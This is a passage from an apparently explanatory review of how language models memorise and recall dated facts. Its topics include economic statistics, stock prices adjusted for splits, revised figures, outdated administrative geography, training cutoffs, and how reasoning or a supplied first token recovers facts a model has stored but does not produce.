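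Their own summary statistics suggest otherwise. They give the standard deviation of GDP growth since 1990 as 4.48 points, so the variance is about 20. The first annualised estimates for the second and third quarters of 2020 were −32.9 and +33.1 percent, and these two quarters alone contribute

((−32.9 − 2.4)² + (33.1 − 2.4)²) / 141 ≈ 15.5

where 2.4 is the average growth rate and 141 is the number of quarters. Year-over-year growth fell by less than 10 percent at its worst and couldn't produce anything like this variance. Both groups therefore appear to have used annualised quarterly growth.

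Part of the gap arises because the two studies asked for different versions of GDP. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the first published estimate. When Crane and colleagues did the same, the error for the 2010s fell from 1.07 to 0.55.

Another part comes from how Crane and colleagues measured errors. They report the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It gives large misses more weight and is never smaller than the average error. But it is at most √n times the average error, where n is the number of answers. In one test, GPT-4o's average error on GDP for 50 quarters from 2011 was 0.05 points, so its root mean squared error was at most √50 × 0.05 ≈ 0.35, still well below 0.55.

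The rest of the gap must come from the models or the questions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for a number directly. Crane and colleagues told Claude to reason step by step first, which helps with many tasks but may hurt this one. Their slides include a sample answer about growth in the last quarter of 1945. The model works through ten points about the end of the war, the fall in government spending and pent-up consumer demand, and then uses this general history to estimate −3.5 percent.

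Kotawala tested the effect of such reasoning on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using monthly stock market returns. Asked directly, the model came within 0.25 points of the true return 34 percent of the time. When it was prompted to think step by step, the share fell to 15 percent. If Sonnet 3.5 behaves similarly, the Federal Reserve figures understate what that model has memorized.

### Why measures of accuracy disagree

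Kotawala's panel, tested in 2026, covers nine commercial and open models. The main series is the market excess return, the monthly return on US shares minus the interest on Treasury bills. It comes from a data library that the economist Kenneth French maintains and that finance researchers use constantly. Kotawala drew three samples of 40 months between 1963 and 2022 and scored the answers in several ways, including these three:

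correlation: r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

average error = mean of |y − x|

hit rate = share of answers with |y − x| ≤ 0.25

Here x is the published value, y is the model's answer, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Correlation measures whether the answers rise and fall with the published values, but not whether they are the right size. The average error measures how far off the answers are, and the hit rate counts how many are close enough to suggest that the model memorized the value.

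These measures can disagree. The US unemployment rate was 4.8, 4.7 and 4.5 percent in the first three months of 2017. A model that answered 5.8, 5.7 and 5.5 would have a correlation of 1, but an average error of one percentage point and a hit rate of zero. A model that answered 4.8, 4.7 and 4.8 would have a hit rate of two in three and an average error of 0.1 percentage points, but a correlation of about −0.2.

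The table gives correlations and hit rates for four of the models on the market excess return. The last column is a calculation, explained below.

| Model | Correlation | Hit rate | Hit rate if errors followed a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 35% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 48% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | 12% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.99 sounds like near-perfect recall, but Opus 4.7 missed by more than 0.25 points in 40 percent of cases. The reason is that monthly returns vary a lot, with a standard deviation σ of about 4.5 points, so errors that are small next to that variation barely lower the correlation. If a model's errors follow a bell curve, their typical size is roughly

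σ√(1 − r²)

For Opus 4.7, whose correlation before rounding was 0.992, this gives 4.5 × 0.126 ≈ 0.57 points, and a bell curve would put 34 percent of such errors below 0.25. All four models had more errors that small than a bell curve predicts. They evidently got some months almost exactly right and others badly wrong, as would happen if they had memorized only some of the series.

GPT-5.4 had a higher hit rate than Sonnet 4.6 but a lower correlation, because a few large misses can sharply lower a correlation. In an earlier sample of 40 months, GPT-5.4's correlation was only 0.70. The hit rate is more useful for judging whether a model can give exact figures, and the correlation for judging whether it can tell good months for shares from bad ones.

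A model can also have a high correlation without remembering particular dates. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both had correlations of 0.99 with monthly average temperatures in the contiguous United States, which Kotawala counts as recall similar to that for market returns. But monthly temperature varies mostly with the season, so a model that knew only the usual temperature for each calendar month would also have a correlation of about 0.99. Sonnet 4.6 came within half a degree Fahrenheit only 36 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 20 percent, with average errors of 1.6 and 1.8 degrees, so the test is poor evidence that they remember individual months.

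The unemployment test is weak for a similar reason. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were within 0.25 points in all 30 months, but repeating the previous month's rate would be that close about nine times in ten. Inflation varies more, and the models' hit rates on it were 100 and 93 percent.

### One library, six series

Besides the market excess return, French's library has monthly figures for related series, including the extra return on small companies' shares over large companies' shares and on shares that have recently risen over those that have fallen. Kotawala asked models about five of these, and no model got more than 15 percent of answers within 0.25 points on any of them. Most of these series vary less than the market return, so a fixed guess near zero would already score several percent.

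All six series come from the same library, so a model that had memorized it would recall them all about equally well. The difference probably comes from text elsewhere. News reports, textbooks and fund commentaries often give the market's return for a month, but few give the return on small companies minus that on large ones. This fits the first premise. Correlation again shows some vaguer recall, since Opus 4.7's pooled correlation on the small-company series was 0.75.

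The same ordering appears among better-known measures of the stock market. The table shows hit rates on monthly returns for 40 months, with each model's best result for the sibling series.

| Model | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Best sibling series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 63% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 23% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 23% | 7% |
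| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 8% | 10% | 10% |

Opus 4.7 gave the S&P 500's return within 0.25 points every time, but its hit rate on the market excess return was 60 percent in the pooled test, even though the two series have a correlation of 0.99. The S&P 500's return is published in many places, while the excess return has to be calculated by subtracting the risk-free rate or looked up in French's data library. Recall was also worse for older figures. For months between 1926 and 1965, the correlation between recalled and actual market excess returns fell to 0.50 for Opus 4.7 and 0.31 for Sonnet 4.6.

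### Smaller and newer models

Not all models have near-exact recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated their test with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its average error on S&P 500 closes was 2.0 percent, and it got the direction right on 61 percent of days. Supplying the two previous closes halved its error, so its recalled closes, too, were often less accurate than simply using the previous day's close.

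Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters whether US GDP growth was above or below 2 percent in each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. They scored each model by the chance that it leaned further towards "above" for a randomly chosen strong quarter than for a randomly chosen weak one, so a model that guesses should score 0.5.

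Models trained only on text from before a fixed date were also tested. One whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have known about. Strong and weak growth come in long stretches, so a model that tends to favour one answer for certain years can match them by luck. A score above 0.5 is therefore not enough to show memory. For S&P 500 closes, the two-closes test deals with a similar problem by measuring how well GPT-4o does when it can't remember.

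Six of the seven open models beat the comparison models that couldn't know the answers. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared quarters from different years, the seven scored between 0.70 and 0.82. For quarters within the same year, they scored between 0.53 and 0.62, too close to chance to distinguish from guessing. Models of this size seem to remember which years had strong growth, but it's unclear from the data whether they remember individual quarters. On a similar question with a threshold of 2.5 percent, GPT-4o was right for 96 percent of quarters.

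There is less evidence on the newest models. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading systems, describes a test in which a date in the prompt led all six 2026-generation models to use hindsight. The survey doesn't report accuracy for each series or how often the models give the exact figure for a date.

### Which series models recall

The evidence for near-exact recall is strongest for a few headline US series in large commercial models: the unemployment rate, inflation, first-reported payroll figures since 2014, and the S&P 500's level since 2009. GPT-4o recalled GDP growth very well and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not, so accuracy depends on the model and probably on how people ask. Recall is far from exact for industrial production, most share prices outside the largest companies, specialised financial series, and daily index levels from the 1990s.

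These series resemble each other much more in how widely their figures are repeated than in how many values they contain. GPT-4o recalls recent S&P 500 closes better than a few hundred month-end prices for a small company, even though the index has thousands of closes. The second premise therefore holds for most dated figures but fails for some of the ones people ask about most.

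## Several versions of one fact: revisions, updates and training cutoffs

The S&P 500's close on 11 July 2017 is a fixed number, but official statistics are often revised as more data arrive or methods improve. An agency publishes a first estimate within weeks and may change it several times. Each published value is a version of the same fact, and the old versions stay on the web beside the new ones. Other facts gain new versions because the world changes, as when a country redraws its provinces.

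A statement in training text has two dates, the date it describes and the date it was written. Text about the economy usually gives the first, since a growth rate means little without a quarter, but often leaves out the second. For example, a textbook that gives growth for a quarter of 1994 rarely mentions which estimate it is quoting. Training reduces the model's prediction error on all such pages alike, so the model learns from every version of a figure.

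### First estimates and revised figures

Crane and colleagues measured how this affects recall of US GDP growth. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for each quarter's rate twice, once as first released and once after all revisions. Its first-release answers were more accurate for the 1960s, 1970s, 2000s and 2010s, and its revised answers were more accurate for the 1980s and 1990s. Newspapers cover first releases and mostly ignore revisions, which may be why the model recalls first releases more accurately for the years since news moved online.

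They then tested what the answers were made of. For the quarters from 1980 to 2019, they fitted each set of answers to a weighted average of the two published figures:

answer ≈ w × first estimate + (1 − w) × revised figure

| The question asked for | Weight on the first estimate | Weight on the revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| The revised figure | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| The first estimate | 0.66 | 0.34 |

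A model that fully distinguished the versions would have weights of 0 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 0 in the second. Suppose the government first reported a quarter's growth as 2 percent and later revised it to 3. The fitted answer is 2.59 when the question asks for the revised figure and 2.34 when it asks for the first. The correct answers differ by 1 percentage point and the model's by 0.25, so naming a different version changes the model's answer by only about a quarter as much as it should.

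The weights don't prove that the model blends numbers. Crane and colleagues averaged ten responses for each quarter, so a model that gave the first estimate four times and the revised figure six times would produce much the same weights as one that always gave something in between. A model that remembered neither figure and roughly estimated growth from the general history of the period would also produce answers related to both, because both measure the same economy. This explanation can't be complete, though, because the weights shift in the right direction when the question changes. Claude has evidently stored something specific to each version, and the wording of the question brings out only part of it.

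This matters most to people who use a model to imitate a forecaster of the past. A forecaster in 1995 had only the first estimates of the latest quarters, but a model has also learned some of the later revisions. Economists use the term look-ahead bias for relying on information that was not yet available at the date in question. A historian who wants the best current figure has the opposite problem, because part of the model's answer comes from estimates that the government has since replaced.

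### When a figure came out

Answering as of an earlier date also requires knowing which figures had been published by then. Crane and colleagues tested this for 13 monthly US series, including consumer prices, unemployment and housing starts. They told the model that it was 5 p.m. on a particular day and asked for the latest month with a published figure. They asked this ten times per series for each day in the 60 weeks from 1 January 2014.

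Claude was rarely wrong about any one series. A day was flagged for a series if more than half of Claude's ten answers named a month whose figure was still unpublished. Fewer than 7 percent of days were flagged for consumer prices, and fewer still for each of the others. But the flagged days differed from series to series, so on 20.2 percent of days, about 85 out of 420, Claude treated an unpublished figure as already out for at least one of the 13 series. If the flagged days never overlapped, an average of 1.6 percent per series would be enough to reach that total.

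Most of these errors fell in the few days before a release, which suggests that the model has learned roughly when a figure comes out but not the exact day. For a date in early January 2015, for example, Claude confidently answered that the December unemployment rate was available. The report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, which would have been 2 January, but that month it came out on 9 January.

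Errors in the other direction were more common. For construction spending, producer prices and housing sales, Claude often gave the previous month's figure as the latest for several days after a new one had appeared. In its written reasoning it sometimes called this conservative, though the prompt hadn't asked for caution. Crane and colleagues tried a new prompt that told Claude to give the newer month's figure whenever it was at least 51 percent sure that figure was out. This raised accuracy for construction spending. For consumer prices, where the two kinds of error had been about equal, it nearly eliminated stale answers but increased premature ones, and accuracy fell. A prompt like this can change which error is more common, but it can't make the model's memory of release dates more precise.

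### Share prices before and after a split

Share prices have several versions for a different reason. When a company splits its shares two for one, each shareholder has twice as many shares, each worth half as much. Data providers then usually halve all the earlier prices so that charts don't show a false crash. Each date before the split now has two prices, the one people paid at the time and the restated one. After several splits, a single date can have half a dozen prices.

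This may explain why Lopez-Lira and colleagues found GPT-4o so inaccurate on Apple's month-end prices and so accurate on those of Meta, which has never split its shares. GPT-4o was nearly as inaccurate on Microsoft's prices from January 1990 to September 2023 as on Apple's, with an average error of 26.6 percent. Underestimates make up about 98 percent of the total error for both Apple and Microsoft. Counting underestimates as negative, the average errors were −35.1 percent for Apple and −25.7 percent for Microsoft. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that prices from long ago are diluted in the training text, but that ought to produce overestimates as well as underestimates.

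Stock splits would make GPT-4o's answers too low if the model gave prices adjusted for later splits and the researchers compared them with the prices people paid at the time. The researchers do seem to have used the prices people paid. Nvidia split its shares ten for one in June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. If the comparison prices had been adjusted for that split, the model's answers would have been about ten times too high, but they were mostly too low.

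The table estimates the error that stock splits alone would cause if GPT-4o remembered every price perfectly, but in restated form. This is an inference from the companies' split dates, not a finding of the paper. Before a four-for-one split, for example, the restated price is a quarter of the original, which counts as an error of 75 percent. The table averages such errors over all the months, first counting every split up to September 2023 and then only splits up to 2007.

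| Company | GPT-4o's average error | Expected, all splits | Expected, splits up to 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1.8% | 90% | 0% |
| Amazon | 8.0% | 91% | 7% |
| Tesla | 10.0% | 81% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 23.9% | 74% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 26.6% | 31% | 31% |
| Apple | 36.4% | 85% | 30% |

GPT-4o clearly does not restate past share prices for every later split. Amazon and Alphabet both split 20-for-1 in 2022, and its answers for the years before that were mostly close to what people paid at the time. Except for Tesla, its answers fit well with prices restated only for the older splits. A plausible reason is that most web pages with share prices from the 1990s were written after the early splits, while prices from the 2010s also appear in news stories published on the day.

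The 2007 dividing line was chosen to match the results, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. The companies with early splits are also the ones with long price histories, so the table can't fully separate the two explanations. Checking individual months would separate them, because if splits are responsible, the wrong answers for old dates should be off by exact ratios, such as a half or a twelfth.

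When the question included the two previous month-end prices, the error fell to 5.9 percent for Apple and 4.6 percent for Microsoft and was no longer heavily skewed in one direction. The split explanation predicts this improvement because earlier prices show the model which scale to use, but a model that had memorized no prices and started from last month's price would improve too.

### When the answer changes

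A revision replaces one number with a similar one. Other updates replace the whole answer, and the old answer has usually had much longer to accumulate in the training text. The arithmetic of training then favours it. Suppose that a share s of the undated statements about a place give the old answer, and that the model assigns the old answer a probability q and the new one the rest. The average penalty is

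−[s ln q + (1 − s) ln(1 − q)]

which is lowest when q = s. If an answer held for 19 years, the new one has held for one, and people wrote about the place at a steady rate throughout, then s is 0.95. A model that always produces its most probable answer gives the old one every time, not 95 percent of the time. The new answer is still in the parameters, and a date in the question can bring it out, because most text that mentions the recent date gives the new answer.

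An administrative reform in Vietnam gave researchers a way to test this. On 1 July 2025 the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) contains questions with exact old and new answers, based on official conversion tables. Questions about the eleven provinces that did not change show whether a model is out of date or simply bad at Vietnamese geography.

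They tested 67 models. A model counted as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of a set of old addresses when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models met this standard. When the question didn't mention the reform, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11 percent of the same addresses. The best of the other six did so for 55 percent, and its developer's template adds the current date to every prompt.

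When the question included "as of" and a recent month, most of the models switched to the new province, and six of them gave it every time. Two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, still gave only the old province for more than half the addresses.

A date works better in the question than in the system prompt, the instructions developers can put ahead of a conversation, where many include today's date. In a follow-up test of 12 models answering without a reasoning step, ten still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of addresses when the system prompt contained today's date. Adding "as of" and a date to the question worked better, and with reasoning turned on it eliminated such answers for seven of eight models. However, with a date in the question, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to place wards from unchanged provinces in neighbouring ones, and their accuracy on those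 wards fell by roughly 20 points.

#### Whether the old answer is wrong

Someone who asks which province the abolished Xuyên Mộc district is in may want the province it belonged to when it existed. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their post-reform names, choosing names that had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 percent of them and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new one first 85 to 93 percent of the time. Opus and Fable thus seem to give the old province for an old address because they take the question to be about the past, whereas DeepSeek and Haiku seem to give it by default.

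The strict score also makes some models seem more out of date than they are. Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone only 2 percent of the time, but in 70 percent of its answers it gave the old province and then mentioned the change. A person would learn about the reform from such an answer, but software that extracts only the first name would return the old province.

Phan and Nguyen didn't measure training text, so the role of repetition is their conjecture, and so is the calculation above. The size of the effect probably also depends on how recent the change is. They cite another group's test of four open models on office holders from 2010 to 2024, in which the models ranked the older holder above the newer one in only 4 to 10 percent of the changes studied. The reform was much more recent when Phan and Nguyen ran their tests, and it changed thousands of local facts that few people write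 about.

### Which year it is

To answer a question about the present, a model needs to estimate the current date, but its training text was written at many different times. A 2019 page that calls PyeongChang the host of the most recent Winter Olympics was correct when it was written, but it still says "most recent" after later Games have made the claim outdated.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tests how models handle facts that change over time. It uses 18 facts that have a latest instance, such as the last Summer Olympics, Nobel Peace Prize and person to become British prime minister. Each answer implies a range of years. For example, a model that names PyeongChang as the last Winter Olympics host is answering as if it were between 2018 and 2021. The researchers asked each question in three wordings and marked the answers by hand. They tested two sizes of OLMo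 2, whose training data end in 2023, each before and after chat training.

No model's answers all fit a single year. Before chat training, 4 percent of the answers were current as of 2023, 81 percent were real but older, and 15 percent did not name an actual holder of the title. After chat training, the models declined more than half the questions, while 25 percent of their responses were current and about 16 percent were out of date. These models have only 1 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The older answers fit the idea that the training data still contains text describing each past holder as the most recent one.

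Grammar gives a much clearer signal. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", and after "In 2050 there", it predicts "will". The researchers found the first year at which present and future verbs became more likely than past ones, and treated it as the current year implied by the model's grammar. Across 13 models without chat training, that year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. Almost every sentence with a year in it teaches the model something about tense, whereas the training data mentions the last holder of a particular prize far less often.

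A third estimate comes from asking the model what year it is. Before chat training, OLMo 2's answers varied with the wording of the question, by as much as 15 years in one version. After chat training, it gave 2023 every time. The answer seems to come from the years in the chat-training examples. After retraining on examples with 200 added to every year, the smaller model answered 2223.

A model can repeat the year it is given without adjusting its verb tenses to match. A version of the model trained to use a year given in its system prompt repeated that year correctly for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, but its verb tenses matched the new year 1.7 percent of the time. Three Qwen3.5 models repeated the stated year perfectly, and the best of them adjusted its tenses for 53 percent of the years. This may be related to what Phan and Nguyen saw, since a model that can repeat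 today's date doesn't necessarily use it when choosing between an old answer and a new one. But verb tenses and provinces involve different kinds of knowledge, and no experiment has connected the two.

### Reported and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a reported cutoff, the date on which a model's training data end. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's knowledge of some subjects often stops short of this date, although people tend to assume the model is up to date on everything until then. The paper introduced the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge of a given subject or source reaches.

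They found it by testing which version of a text a model predicts best. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a copy of each from every month between April 2016 and April 2023. For each copy they computed the model's perplexity, which is the average training penalty per token turned into a more convenient number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A perplexity of 10 means the model did about as well as if each token had been one of ten equally likely options. Cheng and colleagues averaged perplexity over the articles for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5 percent, and looked for the month with the lowest average. Because they used the same articles for every month, the lowest point shows which month's versions the model predicts best.

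For models trained on the Pile, an open text collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, the lowest point was also March 2020, so the method recovered the known date. For RedPajama, whose training data included a March 2023 copy, the lowest point was in 2019. The model Falcon-RW had a low point around January 2020, although its developers had removed Wikipedia's own pages from its training text.

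To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training text, nearly 4 trillion tokens, for passages resembling the Wikipedia articles and matched each one to the closest monthly version. The months with the most matches were broadly those with the lowest perplexity. They found two causes. First, new snapshots of the web contain many old pages. A snapshot from 2023 includes sites that copied a Wikipedia article in 2019 and never updated it, which is also how Falcon-RW learned Wikipedia's content. Second, deduplication software catches identical text but misses near-copies, so an article that changed slightly every month can survive in dozens of versions, most of them older than the official copy.

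However, the same test on New York Times stories, which mostly stay as published, gave a cutoff that matched the end of the training data. So a model can be current on news and years behind on pages that people keep revising. This especially affects dated figures, because a first estimate usually appears in a news story and the revised one in a table that somebody updates.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports that cutoffs from this perplexity method miss the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average, three times as much as cutoffs from the paper's own verb test. The comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who set out to measure the lag and not the end date, but it does show how large the lag can be. Llama 3.1 8B has training data up to December 2023, but the version of Wikipedia it predicted best was from May 2019.

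#### Testing cutoffs with news questions

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies rarely provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead used 1,713 ordinary questions, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. All were about events that nobody could have predicted, with about seven questions for every week since the start of 2021. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human markers. A statistical procedure then looked for dates at which a model's average score dropped and stayed lower.

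| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Dates at which scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

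For GPT-4o, the reported cutoff, the date when its answers get worse, and the cutoff it gives when asked all agree. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, they don't. Its answers got worse ten months before its reported cutoff, and the cutoff it gives is two years earlier still. Models are unreliable about their own cutoffs, perhaps for the same reason that OLMo 2 could answer 2223. September 2021 was the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, so a great deal of text about chatbots repeats that date.

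Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Part of each drop comes from the model declining to answer. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops reflect separate phases of training, a thorough first phase and then a lighter update.

The first drop may not mark the end of the data used in the first phase of training, because 11 of the 35 models tested, from nine different companies, have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended that phase with data from the same fortnight. The shared timing more likely has a common cause, such as harder questions from that point on or a change in how much news the public web archives contain. The final drops vary much more between models and usually fall within a few months of the cutoff date the developer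 reported.

#### The last year before the cutoff

As noted earlier, Claude Sonnet 3.5's errors on economic statistics roughly doubled in the year before its reported cutoff of April 2024. Its performance on the news questions first drops at September 2023, in the middle of that period.

Crane and colleagues measured the doubling in error over a moving window of six quarters, so the error in the newest quarters must have more than doubled. If the two older quarters in the last window were as accurate as before, the four newest must have been about 2.3 times worse. Some of that was unavoidable because the final window includes the second quarter of 2024, which had barely begun when the training data ended, so the model's answers for it were forecasts. But the error had already been climbing for most of a year, through quarters whose figures had been published.

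The samples of quarters are small, and Crane and colleagues are cautious about the cause. If the cause is the delay before books and papers discuss a figure, collecting data faster wouldn't help much, because most of the text that will repeat a recent figure doesn't exist yet.

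## Facts a model has stored but does not produce

Phan and Nguyen found that some models gave the old province for a Vietnamese address until the question included a date. Those models had stored the new province but failed to produce it. Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues showed that models do badly on questions about rare facts. If models often fail to produce facts they have stored, those results are weaker evidence that the models never memorized the rare facts, because they may have memorized them and failed to recall them.

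Calderon and colleagues built the test described in the first section to tell these cases apart. It compares how well a model completes the original passage with how well it answers ordinary questions.

### Wikipedia facts, stored and recalled

A language model picked out facts from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles and wrote questions about them. A check that used web search discarded questions with more than one possible answer, which left 2,150 facts. Thirteen models answered ten questions about each fact, eight times each, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, a model writes out intermediate text before its answer. Some models are specially trained to do this, and the others did it because the prompt told them to think step by step.

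| Model | Not stored | Stored, never recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 11% | 15% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 20% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23% | 32% | 9% | 36% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 85% | 13% | 1% | 1% |

(The table leaves out facts that a model got right with reasoning although it failed the encoding test, which were at most 1 percent for these models.)

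GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, however, Gemini 3 Pro had stored but could not recall 26 percent of the facts, and GPT-5 had stored but could not recall 34 percent. In the Gemma 3 rows, the larger model stored far more than the smaller one but could not recall much of what it stored. Missing storage explains most of the smallest model's errors, so the older reading of the evidence still suits small models.

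Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly. Two of those questions reverse the fact by giving the object and asking for the subject. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it answered both direct questions for 83 percent and both reverse questions for 74 percent, but all four for only about 65 percent. For roughly half of the stored facts it didn't "know", it could still answer the direct questions, which follow the order in which Wikipedia states the fact.

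Only the direct question matters for dated figures, because the reverse question can have several right answers. For example, the unemployment rate in March 2017 is a single figure, but several months had a rate of 4.5 percent. The fairer estimate of failed recall is therefore the 17 percent of stored facts that GPT-5 missed when asked directly. Rewording a question made no detectable difference in any of 104 comparisons, so a user who gets a wrong answer is unlikely to get the right one by rephrasing the question.

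### Popular and rare facts

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 85 percent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63 percent of the rare ones. The other leading models showed the same pattern.

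The first premise still holds because it concerns recall, which still rises with popularity, but the explanation changes. In the largest models, repetition seems to affect how easily a model can recall a stored fact more than whether it stores the fact. The gap in storage between popular and rare facts was much larger in small models such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### What reasoning adds

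Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, at least in models trained to reason. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11. These gains are surprising because a question such as where Oasis first played doesn't need multi-step logic.

Three explanations are possible. Reasoning could make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It could let the model work the answer out from other facts. Or it could help the model find the stored fact, for instance by having it write down related details that make the answer more probable. Calderon and colleagues reject the first because reasoning made these models right more consistently, which luck wouldn't do. They prefer the third because reasoning recovered less than 20 percent of the facts that models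 had not stored. But, as they acknowledge, a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work the answer out, so this evidence doesn't fully rule out the second.

*Thinking to Recall* supports the third explanation and also found that reasoning brings out single facts that a model can't otherwise reach. However, when a model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Choosing reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy.

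The benefit of reasoning probably depends on training. In the table above, reasoning recovered 64 percent of GPT-5's stored but unrecalled facts. It recovered 34 percent for GPT-4.1 and 21 percent for the larger Gemma 3, which were only instructed to think step by step. The instruction made the Gemma 3 models more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it every time.

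Models trained to reason aren't necessarily good at recalling the facts they have stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that their default reasoning did not produce their best recall. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved their recall.

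### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, traced many recall failures to the first token of the answer. They gave about 12,000 English questions to 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. When a model answered wrongly, they asked the question again with the first token of the correct answer filled in. They counted only answers of two or more tokens, so the model always had to supply the rest.

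This one token corrected 22 to 49 percent of each model's errors, and more than 40 percent in all but the three weakest models. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 3,058 questions wrong. The first token corrected 47 percent of those errors but made 4 percent of the originally correct answers wrong.

The models' uncertainty also peaked at the first token. Sok and colleagues measured it as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

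Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. H is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the model spreads its probability over more tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the first token alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer.

#### Recognition or a hint

The first token of an answer is also a hint. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris if told that the name starts with P. A random first token made every model worse, and a plausible but wrong one did the same in the two models that Sok and colleagues checked. These results show that the token has to be correct, but they don't rule out guessing, because a hint also has to be correct to help.

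To separate recognition from hinting, they used questions for which the right start was not among the model's likely candidates. They paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as two cities, and whose correct starts the model assigned about equal probability. They tested each question with both its own correct start and its partner's. If one answer is Paris and the other is London, the model continues from "P" and from "L" on both questions. Each start is right for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that is easy to continue whatever the question, as "Leon" is with "ardo", gives no advantage.

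If the start of an answer were only a hint, a model should continue as confidently from an incorrect start as from the correct one. The two starts changed the model's answer about equally often, but the four models tested continued more confidently from the correct start on 60 to 67 percent of the questions, where chance would give 50. If a model recognised some correct starts every time and did no better than chance on the rest, it would have recognised between a fifth and a third of them. So the models do recognise some correct starts, but on these hard questions much of the benefit of supplying the start could still come from the hint.

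Reasoning without any hint gives better evidence that the models had stored the answers. Sok and colleagues had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times. Among the errors that the first-token hint fixed, at least one attempt was right for 77 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model and 62 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model. Among all errors, the figures were 59 and 47 percent. One success in 16 is a loose standard, though, and a model can't identify which attempt succeeded.

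Models also have trouble finding the right start on their own. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B start its answer with each letter and digit in turn. For 64 percent of questions, at least one of the 36 answers was right, but picking the answer the model rated most probable raised accuracy only from 50 to 52 percent. When the model's own answer started with the wrong character, it was usually more confident continuing from that character than from the right one.

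### Dates and numbers

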